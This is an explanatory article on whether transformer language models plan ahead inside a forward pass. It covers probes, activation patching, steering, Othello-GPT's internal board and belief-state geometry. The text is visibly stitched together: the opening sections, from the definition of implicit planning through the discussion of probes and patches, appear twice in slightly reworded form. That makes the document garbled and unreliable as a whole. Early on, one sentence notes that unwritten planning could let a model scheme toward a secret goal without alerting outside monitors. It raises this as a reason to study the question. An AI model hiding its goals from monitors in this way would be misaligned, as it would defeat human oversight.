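# Implicit planning in transformer language models: whether they weigh consequences before they write

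## What planning inside a forward pass would mean

A transformer language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In training, it learns to predict the next token of existing text. Yet its output often reads as if the model had chosen the ending before it began. For example, a line of verse ends on a fitting rhyme, or a program defines a variable on its first line that it needs on its tenth. One possible explanation is implicit planning, in which the model works towards a later word or goal in its internal computations without writing the plan down. In chain of thought, by contrast, a model writes out its reasoning as text before it answers, as many models do.

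The rival explanation is improvisation. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a model that picks each token as it comes and finds a rhyming word, for example, only when it reaches the end of the line. A planner and an improviser can write the same text, so reading it will not always tell them apart. The difference also matters in practice, because unwritten planning could let a model scheme, or work towards a secret goal, without alerting outside monitors, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out.

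### From text to the next token

Given the text "The capital of Texas", the network splits it into tokens, gives each one a position, and looks up a starting vector for each, called its embedding. Each position then has its own running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added, and it does no processing itself. In large models the vector can have tens of thousands of dimensions. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers that read from the stream and write to it.

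A layer has two parts. One, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. The other, attention, consists of several "heads" that move information between positions. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, a head computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ there, and then adds to position $i$ the quantity

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices and the weights $A_{ij}$ settle how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The sum runs only over $j \le i$. A position can draw on itself and on what came before it, never on what comes after.

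After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token, perhaps " is", and appends it to the text. The network then runs again to get the next token. Each run is called a forward pass, and the vectors it computes along the way are called activations, or hidden states.

This procedure allows the computation at a position to help predict tokens beyond the next one. During training, an error on a later token adjusts the computations at the earlier positions that fed into it, so training can favour computation at "Texas" that becomes useful only two tokens later.

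### Room for a plan

A common objection is that a model can carry a plan from one token to the next only in the visible text. On this view, each new token is added to the input and the next pass starts from the text alone, so anything the model computed but didn't write is lost.

Later positions can still use the activations at earlier ones. In ordinary use, the software stores the keys and values that attention needs from each earlier position in the key-value cache. Deleting the cache would make no substantive difference, because the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, and running the network over the same text again would reproduce them. So whatever the network computed at "Texas" is still available when it chooses the token after " is".

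In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) built vectors for nine concepts in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Adding the "cat" vector while the model generates text makes it bring up cats unprompted. The researchers added a concept vector to the model's middle layers while it processed a prewritten opening exchange, then removed the vector and asked whether a concept had been injected. When the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The text was the same in both conditions, so the difference must have come through the cache.

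The effect was fragile. Without the explanatory document, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%, and injections also shifted the answers to some unrelated trick questions by up to 25.8 percentage points. Both findings make it harder to call the result introspection, but they matter much less here, since any shift shows that later tokens can depend on something absent from the text. The experiment cannot show that models put their own plans into the cache, because the experimenters inserted the content.

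A value that the network has computed is also available to only some later operations, as the essay *information flow in transformers* explains. An attention head in layer 41 takes as input the output of layer 40 at its own position and earlier ones. If a plan forms in layer 40, only layers 41 and above can use it at later positions. The model can send information back to the lowest layers only by writing a token.

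The objection is partly right, because in normal operation the cached activations are a function of the text and the model's weights, so they cannot hold a secret independent of the text. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turn this into a theorem about games in which one player must keep a hidden word. Suppose the board shows "_a_er", which fits both "water" and "paper", and the other player guesses "t". An honest host must answer yes if the word is "water" and no if it is "paper". A chat model that sees only the transcript has one distribution over replies, which cannot match both answers. In their tests, they let a game run and then split the conversation into branches, asking for the secret in one branch and whether it was a particular candidate in each of the others. Standard chat models failed regardless of size.

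The proof compares two conversations with identical transcripts but different secrets. Planning the end of a sentence requires only that the model arrive at the same word from the same transcript every time, so the proof does not rule it out. The network computes such a plan from the text, but a reader of the text cannot see it.

### Four claims of rising strength

People who say that a language model "thinks ahead" may mean quite different things. It helps to separate four claims.

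1. The model represents the current situation. Its activations hold facts that the text implies without stating them, such as where the pieces stand after a list of moves.
2. Its activations contain information about text to come.
3. A represented goal causes both the later word and the words leading to it.
4. The model compares alternatives by their likely results, and its choice depends on the comparison.

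Evidence for one of these claims is regularly presented as evidence for the next, even though the claims differ greatly. Anyone who knows the current situation can often guess what comes next, so claim 2 may follow almost automatically from claim 1. Hanna and Ameisen describe a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. One could probably predict many of its future tokens from its activations, but counting in twos requires no planning. Claim 3 excludes this case because it requires a goal that influences the steps toward it.

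Claim 4 is stronger still, because it requires look-ahead. The network must compute what would follow from a candidate ending, as a chess player works out the reply to a move, and the result must affect which ending it picks. A model that always heads for the first suitable ending its associations supply would satisfy claim 3 but not claim 4, because it compares nothing. Even having two candidate endings active at once would not be enough, because the stronger one might win by association alone, regardless of where either leads.

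### Forward planning, backward planning and the word "is"

Claim 3 has two halves, which the literature calls forward planning and backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later token or concept that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to produce that token more than one step later, which is forward planning. It must also cause the model to write a context that "licenses" the token, meaning one in which the token fits. This is backward planning, because the model works back from the goal to the words before it.

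*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines planning in nearly the same way, but requires causation only for *successful* planning. It defines forward planning as creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of the goal, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the words in between. Planning is successful if the representations causally contribute to the goal token and the intermediate words make that token more likely. Forward planning in this sense therefore amounts to little more than claim 2, whereas the same term in Hanna and Ameisen already covers half of claim 3. Hanna and Ameisen's stricter sense is more useful because it doesn't count a representation as a plan just because it can be read. But *What's the Plan?* adds a condition that is easy to measure, by showing a model the intermediate words alone and checking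 whether the goal word has become more likely.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why both halves are necessary. Hanna and Ameisen suppose that a model has read as far as "Texas" and that an "Austin" representation is already active there. If deleting that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the representation was a cause of the word, and the condition for forward planning holds.

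If the model planned backward, the early "Austin" would have to be part of the reason it wrote "is". That is unlikely, because "is" would follow "The capital of Texas" even if the model had never encountered Austin. The early representation looks more like an answer that the network retrieved early and kept until it was needed. In "Someone who handles financial records is", by contrast, the next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant", so an early representation of "accountant" is useful for choosing the article.

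Nainani and colleagues turned the two halves into a test they could run on many prompts. They look for an internal feature (a direction in the activations that tends to stand for one concept) that promotes a future word. Then they subtract the feature and let the model continue writing. The feature counts as a plan if the next token changes, at least one word in between changes, and the future word disappears. In one programming task, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, sorts a list of pairs by the second element, using an instruction that contains the index 1. A feature for "1" is already active just before the model writes a comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

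This is much better evidence of backward planning than "Austin", because the comma makes room for the argument that contains the "1". However, the test only requires the words in between to change. It does not check that the original words suited the goal better than the new ones, so a suppression that merely disturbed the model could pass. The researchers partly addressed this by excluding cases where the output turned to nonsense or the future word was already in the prompt.

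### What probes, patches and steering can establish

Researchers test these claims with three main tools, each of which supports a different kind of conclusion. Much of the disagreement about planning comes from treating results from one tool as if they came from another.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) use the simplest kind, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, which takes an activation $h$ and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They trained such probes on ordinary text to predict the token that the model would write up to eight places later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight places the probe did no better than a guess from word frequencies. Success at that range would have shown that the information was present, but not that the model used it, since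 attention may copy information to a position where no later computation uses it. A probe can therefore support only claims 1 and 2.

Patchscopes can serve a similar purpose. It moves an activation into a different prompt and has the model describe the activation's contents. Used this way, it is still a way of reading activations.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other at a chosen layer and position, and checks whether the output changes. If replacing the activation at "Texas" with the one at "Ohio" from the prompt "The capital of Ohio" changes the answer to "Columbus", then something in that activation affected the answer.

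## What planning inside a forward pass would mean

A transformer language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It is trained to predict the next token of existing text, yet its output often reads as if the model had chosen the ending before it began. For example, a line of verse ends on a rhyme, or the first line of a program sets up a variable that isn't needed until the tenth. One possible explanation is implicit planning, in which the model works towards a later word or goal in its internal calculations without writing the plan down. Chain of thought, by contrast, is reasoning that many models write out as text before an answer.

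The rival explanation is improvisation. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a model that picks each token as it comes and finds a rhyming word, for example, only when it reaches the end of the line. Planning and improvisation can produce the same text, so reading the text will not always show which one the model used. The difference matters in practice because unwritten planning could let a model scheme (work towards a secret goal) without alerting outside monitors, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out.

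### From text to the next token

Given the text "The capital of Texas", the network splits it into tokens, gives each one a position, and looks up a starting vector for each, called its embedding. Each position then has its own running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added, and it does no processing itself. In large models the vector can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers that read from and write to the stream.

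A layer has two parts. One, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. The other, attention, consists of several "heads" that move information between positions. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, a head computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ there, and then adds to position $i$ the quantity

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices and the weights $A_{ij}$ settle how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The sum runs only over $j \le i$. A position can draw on itself and on what came before it, never on what comes after.

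After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks a token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again to get the next token. Each run is called a forward pass, and the vectors the network computes during it are called activations, or hidden states.

This procedure allows the computation at a position to help predict tokens beyond the next one. When the model mispredicts a late token, training adjusts the computations at the earlier positions that fed into that prediction, so it can favour computation at "Texas" that becomes useful only two tokens later.

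### Room for a plan

A common objection is that a model can carry a plan from one token to the next only in the visible text. On this view, the model emits a token, the token joins the input, and the next pass starts from the text alone, so anything else the model had computed is lost.

But later positions can still use the activations from earlier ones. The software normally stores the keys and values, the quantities that attention needs from each earlier position, in the key-value cache, and later positions read from it. Deleting the cache would not substantively change the result, because the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, and running the network over the same text again would reproduce them. So whatever the network computed at "Texas" is still available when it produces the token after "is".

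In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) built vectors for nine concepts in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Adding the "cat" vector while the model generates text, for example, makes it bring up cats unprompted. They added a concept vector to the model's middle layers while it processed an opening exchange whose wording they had fixed in advance, then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. With a prompt that explained how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The text was the same in both conditions, so the difference must have travelled through the cache.

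The effect was fragile. Without the explanatory document, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%, and injections also shifted the answers to some unrelated trick questions by up to 25.8 percentage points. Both findings make it harder to call the result introspection, but they matter much less here, because any shift shows that later tokens can depend on something absent from the text. The experiment cannot show that models put their own plans into the cache, because the experimenters injected the content.

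Another restriction is that only some later operations can use a value the network has computed, as the essay *information flow in transformers* explains. A head in layer 41 works on the output of layer 40, at its own position and at earlier ones. If a plan forms in layer 40, layers 41 and above can use it at later positions, but lower layers cannot. The model can send information back to the bottom of the stack only by writing a token.

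The objection is partly right, because in normal operation the cached activations are a function of the text and the model's weights, so they cannot hold a secret that is independent of the text. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove a theorem about this for games in which one player must keep a hidden word. Suppose the board shows "_a_er", which fits both "water" and "paper", and the other player guesses "t". An honest host with "water" in mind must answer yes, and one with "paper" must answer no. A chat model that sees only the transcript has one distribution over replies, which cannot match both hosts. To test models, they let a game run and then split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate. Standard chat models failed regardless of size.

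The proof compares two conversations with identical transcripts and different secrets. A plan for the end of a sentence requires only that the model compute the same word from the same transcript every time, and the proof does not rule this out. The network computes such a plan from the text, but a reader of the text cannot see it.

### Four claims of rising strength

People who say that a language model "thinks ahead" may mean quite different things. It helps to separate four claims.

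1. The model represents the current situation. Its activations hold facts that the text implies without stating them, such as where the pieces stand after a list of moves.
2. Its activations contain information about text to come.
3. A represented goal causes both the later word and the words leading to it.
4. The model compares alternatives by their likely results, and its choice depends on the comparison.

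Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for the next, even though the claims differ greatly. Knowing the current situation is often enough to guess what follows, so if claim 1 holds, claim 2 may require little more. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. One could probably predict many of its future tokens from its activations, yet counting in twos requires no planning. This example doesn't satisfy claim 3, which requires a goal that affects the steps leading to it.

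Claim 4 is stronger still because it requires look-ahead, meaning that the network computes what would follow from a candidate ending, as a chess player works out the reply to a move, and the result affects which candidate it picks. A model that always writes toward the first suitable ending its associations supply would satisfy claim 3 but not claim 4, because it compares nothing. Even having two candidate endings active at once would not be enough, because the model might pick the one with the stronger associations regardless of where either leads.

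### Forward planning, backward planning and the word "is"

Claim 3 has two halves, known in the literature as forward planning and backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later token or concept, and that representation does both. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to produce that token more than one step later. In backward planning, it causes the model to write a context that "licenses" the token, meaning one in which the token fits, so the model works back from the goal to the words before it.

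Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, define planning in nearly the same way. For them, forward planning is creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of the goal, and backward planning is using those representations to generate the words in between. Only *successful* planning requires that the representations causally contribute to the goal word and that the intermediate words make it more likely. Their "forward planning" therefore amounts to little more than claim 2, whereas the same phrase in Hanna and Ameisen is already half of claim 3. Hanna and Ameisen's stricter sense is more useful because it doesn't count a representation as a plan merely because the goal can be read from it. But Maar and colleagues' condition on the intermediate words is easy to test by showing a model those words alone and checking whether the goal word has become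 likelier.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why both halves are necessary. Hanna and Ameisen suppose that a model has read as far as "Texas" and that an "Austin" representation is already active. If deleting that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, then the representation was a cause of the word, and the condition for forward planning holds.

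If the model planned backward, the early representation of "Austin" would have to be part of the reason it wrote "is". That is unlikely, because even a model that had never encountered the name "Austin" could write "is" after "The capital of Texas". The early representation looks more like an answer that the network retrieved as soon as it could but didn't use until later in the sentence. In "Someone who handles financial records is", by contrast, the next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". The article depends on the noun, so an early representation of "accountant" would help the model choose the article.

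Nainani and colleagues turned the two halves into a test they could run on many prompts. They look for an internal feature (a direction in the activations that tends to represent one concept) that promotes a future word. Then they subtract the feature and let the model continue writing. The feature counts as a plan if the next token changes, at least one word in between changes, and the future word disappears. In one programming task, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, sorts a list of pairs by the second element, using an instruction that contains the index 1. A feature for "1" is already active just before the model writes a comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

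This is a much better sign of backward planning than "Austin", because the comma makes room for the argument that contains the "1". However, the test requires the words in between to change without checking that the original words suited the goal better than the new ones, so a suppression that merely disturbed the model could pass. The researchers partly addressed this by excluding cases where the output became nonsense. They also excluded cases where the future word was already in the prompt.

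### What probes, patches and steering can establish

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) use a simple probe, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, which takes an activation $h$ and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They trained such probes on ordinary text to predict the token the model would write up to eight places later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight places the probe did no better than a guess from word frequencies. Success at that range would have shown that the information was present, but not that the model used it, since attention may copy information to a position where no later computation uses it. A probe can therefore support only claims 1 and 2.

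Patchscopes can serve a similar purpose. It inserts an activation into a different prompt and has the model put the activation's contents into words. Although this intervenes in the model's computation, it is still a method of reading activations when used this way.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other at a chosen layer and position, and checks how the output changes. If replacing the activation at "Texas" with the activation at "Ohio" from a second prompt makes the model answer "Columbus", then something in that activation mattered to the answer. But editing the prompt would have had the same effect, so this patch shows only that the answer depends on the prompt. To find a plan, the researcher has to patch at a position where the goal could be present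 but the cue for it is not.

Ma and Rui did this with rhymed couplets, at the line break after the first line. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested, probes could read information about the coming rhyme there. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet on a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other couplet's rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer, though this figure comes from five pairs of prompts and has a wide confidence interval (48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B the rate stayed near zero at every layer, which suggests that these two models did not depend on the information at the line break, even though probes could read it there.

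Steering means adding a chosen vector to an activation to push the model towards a concept. To push from "eye" to "heart", Maar and colleagues take the mean activation over questions whose answer is "heart", subtract the mean over questions whose answer is "eye", multiply by 1.5, and add the result at a single position near the end of a new question. The answers moved towards the new noun, and the article moved from "an" towards "a", in all 23 models. The change in article is more telling than the change in noun, because a question's topic has hardly any bearing on "a" or "an" except through the noun that follows. The noun may have changed only because the vector altered what the question seemed to be about.

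This is evidence for claim 3, with a reservation. An added vector can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. A successful intervention therefore shows that the model can respond to such a signal, but not how much it relies on one without the intervention. Removing a representation that arose naturally, as in the "Austin" case, tests that more directly.

To test claim 4, a researcher has to find where the network represents the result of each alternative, change one result while keeping the alternatives the same, and see whether the model's choice changes. Patching in a different goal can't test this claim, because a model that compares nothing would also follow the new goal.

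## A transformer that tracks an Othello board

Claim 1, that a model's activations represent the current situation, is hard to test on ordinary prose because nobody can list everything a page implies. In a board game, the moves so far determine where every piece stands, so researchers can compare a network's activations with the true position. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with Othello in *Emergent World Representations*.

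In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can therefore change colour several times during a game, although its square appears only once in the list of moves.

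Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the previous moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square players can fill. The training data didn't describe the board or the rules, or indicate that C4 is next to B4. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game version and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this accuracy. When the researchers trained a new version without any games that open at C5, a quarter of the game tree, its error rate was still 0.02%.

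They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe with one hidden layer got 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the low error rate came mostly from what Othello-GPT had learned. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to hearing an unseen creature call out legal moves in your game, then finding two sorts of seeds laid out on a grid in the exact position of your discs.

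### Editing the board

The model's internal representation of the board might still have no effect on its moves, like the rhyme information that Ma and Rui could read at the line break in Qwen and Llama. Li and colleagues therefore changed a disc in that representation and checked whether the model's next predicted move changed.

They begin with a partial game and the board $B$ that the probe reports. They choose one square, say E6, and define a target board $B'$ that is identical except that E6 is black instead of white. Then they take the activation $x$ at the latest move, in a middle layer, and adjust it in small steps:

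$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probe, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The updates change only the activation, not the probe's weights, and continue until the probe classifies E6 as holding a black disc.

One such edit isn't enough, because the next layer also uses the activations at earlier moves, which still carry the old position. In one example the researchers give, the network restored the original disc one layer later. So they repeat the edit at each remaining layer. They then count the legal moves on $B'$, take that many of the network's top predictions, and compare the two sets. Each illegal move among the predictions counts as one error, as does each legal move missing from them.

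Over 1,000 test positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions scored against the same target boards. In a second set of 1,000, which used target boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. I find the second set more convincing because the network could not have learned from any transcript which moves follow from an impossible position.

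 Activation patching could not have run this test, because a patch from another game can only install a position that some game reaches.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes had failed, with error rates that never fell below 20%, so the more flexible probe might have been reconstructing part of the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by replacing the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy, against about 75% with the old labels.

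The turn order explains the gap. A single direction in the activations represents "mine", which is black on odd moves and white on even ones, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse direction with every move. Representing discs relative to the current player also suits the game, because the rules are the same for both colours.

With these directions, editing the board takes one vector addition per layer. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the "mine" direction for that square, which gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

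They also found that the network has another way to find legal moves besides its internal board. From about move 30, it often had the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe could first read the whole board. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, so a cruder check may be enough. But editing the internal board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, which suggests that the network uses the board alongside some shortcut.

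### When the text leaves the situation open

A list of Othello moves fixes the position, but most text is compatible with several situations. The best a predictor can do is assign a probability to each situation, and this set of probabilities is called a belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers learn to do this. They trained on data from hidden Markov models, simple machines that move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token at each step. The transformer receives only the tokens.

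Let $\eta$ be a row vector with the probability of each hidden state, and let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry $i,j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ while emitting token $x$. After token $x$, the correct new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule for a hidden state that changes.

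Their simplest example is a machine that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random choice of 0 or 1. Suppose a predictor starts at an unknown point and reads "01". The random digit must come next, and a 0 must follow it. If the predictor reads "10" instead, either digit could have been the random one. The two beliefs about the machine's position give the same prediction for the next token, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. They give different predictions for the token after that, which is certain to be 0 after "01" but has a three-in-four chance of being 1 after "10".

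Shai and colleagues found that a network trained only to predict the next token keeps such differences. They used a process with 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction, and fitted a linear map from the activations of all layers to the correct beliefs. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched the true distances ($R^2 = 0.95$), whereas next-token predictions explained them poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). In another process, with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map recovered this fractal from the residual stream, but not when the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

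Here claim 2 follows from claim 1, with no goal involved. But the evidence is weaker than for Othello. The machines had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

### One board or many local rules

A person following an Othello game from a list of moves would update the board one move at a time. Othello-GPT must work out the board some other way because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, updating it move by move would require a layer for each move, up to 60, and the model has eight layers.

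The model seems to track the board partly through a large stock of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found in an early layer. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule applies only to these particular squares and doesn't depend on whose disc is on D4, so it will sometimes be wrong.

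To see how common such neurons are, Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each one to predict its activity from the state of the board. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons whose rules covered one particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a given square legal. For moves outside the central squares, the model's probability for the move fell by more than 90% in 34% of positions with that pattern, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe. In the other two-thirds of positions with the pattern, the probability did not fall that far, so the network must also use mechanisms that the trees miss.

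*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites related work as showing that Othello-GPT's world model is "fragmented". This criticism concerns how the network computes the board more than whether it has one. Many local rules can together track a board, and the rules that Singh and colleagues found take the state of squares as their input. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) also suggests that the board's encoding is less piecemeal than it looks when each square is probed separately. The more serious worry is that nothing guarantees the local rules will be consistent with each other in unfamiliar games. The edits to impossible boards don't settle this, because they test only how the network gets from the board to legal moves, not how it gets from moves to the board.

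### Good predictions from an incoherent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests for such disagreement using only a model's outputs. The paper first shows why accuracy on the next move is a poor guide. In a version of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, where players drop discs into columns until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, even though it keeps no record of the board.

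They propose two better tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both (compression). If they lead to different positions, the continuations it allows should differ as the rules require (distinction). On taxi routes through Manhattan, transformers chose a legal next turn almost every time, and probes could read the current intersection in over 90% of cases. But the best of them passed the compression test only half the time, and the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets.

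The Othello results depend on the training data:

| Version of Othello-GPT | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Fully legal games when 10% of moves are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 97% |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.27 | 5% |

Critics of the world-model reading can point to the failures of the model trained on championship games, but the model trained on random games, whose internal board Nanda and colleagues edited, passes the same tests. The scoring may also penalize the championship model unfairly. It counts a move as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%, and a model of expert play should give bad but legal moves less than that. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* calls such thresholds sensitive and proposes a method without them. But the championship model also fails the detour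 test, which doesn't use the threshold. Expert games cover only a narrow range of positions, so a network trained on them may never need rules that hold elsewhere.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network reuses its model of the world on a new task. They assigned each state a random label, fine-tuned the network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to other sequences that reach the same state. Networks trained on Othello tended to generalise according to which next moves were legal instead of the full board position. A transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted the paths of planets well, even in new solar systems, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to output gravitational forces, the law implied by its answers did not resemble Newton's.

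This is consistent with the editing experiments, because a network can use the board as an intermediate step towards legal moves and still draw on the legal moves when it learns something new. But the result makes "world model" a generous name for what Othello-GPT has, if the phrase implies knowledge that carries over to other tasks.

### Evidence from ordinary language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with accuracy of up to 99%, and that the models' board features were very similar. The original result was therefore not limited to one small network. However, these models were trained on Othello games, and being able to read the board layout from a model doesn't show that it would pass the tests of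 coherence.

Evidence from ordinary text is thinner. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that linear probes can read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from Llama-2's activations. These are fixed facts, whereas the state of an Othello board changes with every move. Vafa and colleagues tested situations set up by the text itself, giving chat models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4, a 2023 model, solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it passed the compression test only 21% of the time. The models could reason in writing before they answered, so these results are evidence about their overall consistency but only weak evidence about what a single forward pass represents.

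### Why legal moves need no foresight

Even a perfect internal board would not establish claim 4. To determine whether a move is legal, Othello-GPT has to detect a line of opposing discs with one of the player's own at the far end, but it doesn't need to consider the opponent's reply. A legal move must flip at least one disc, but that consequence only determines whether the move is allowed. The version trained on random games learned to give all legal moves about the same probability, whether they win or lose the game.

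The championship version is more likely to weigh consequences, because the players in its training data were trying to win. Li and colleagues changed the represented state of one square at a time and measured the effect on the predicted move. In the random-game version, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal, while in the championship version many others mattered too, so the wider position clearly affects its choice. But a network could learn from expert games that certain moves go with certain positions without ever computing where those moves lead.

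Editing the board can't separate these explanations, because changing the present position changes both the associations it triggers and the outcomes of every available move. Separating them requires evidence about moves not yet played. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports evidence of this kind for a chess engine whose output in some positions depends on its representation of future moves.

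## Reading future text from present activations

Claim 2 is about text that the model has yet to write, whereas Othello-GPT's activations describe a board that already exists. To test the claim, researchers save a model's activations at some point, let the model continue, and check how much of the continuation they can recover from the saved activations. They can usually recover some of it. Explaining why the information was there is harder, because a model could carry it for reasons unrelated to planning.

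### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to read future text from the activations of GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New" and then "York". The activation at "in" has to lead to "New", the next word. Pal and colleagues asked whether they could also predict "York" from that activation.

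They compared several ways of reading a later token from an activation. One was a linear map trained to predict the token directly. Another, like Patchscopes, inserted the activation into an unrelated prompt, such as "The multi-tokens present here are". The most successful version replaced the words of the prompt with ten vectors trained to make the model produce the original continuation.

With the trained prompt, the prediction for the second token ahead matched GPT-J's output about 48% of the time. A bigram model, which uses only counts of how often one token follows another, matched it 20.1% of the time. The linear maps matched it about 25% of the time at the middle layer where the trained prompt worked best.

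The 48% is probably too high. The researchers tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. When they tested for "York" with a transplanted activation, they also first added "New" to the prompt, which is a strong hint. The linear maps got no such hint, which may explain part of their lower score. Accuracy rose from 26% where GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30% to 95% where that probability was above 90%.

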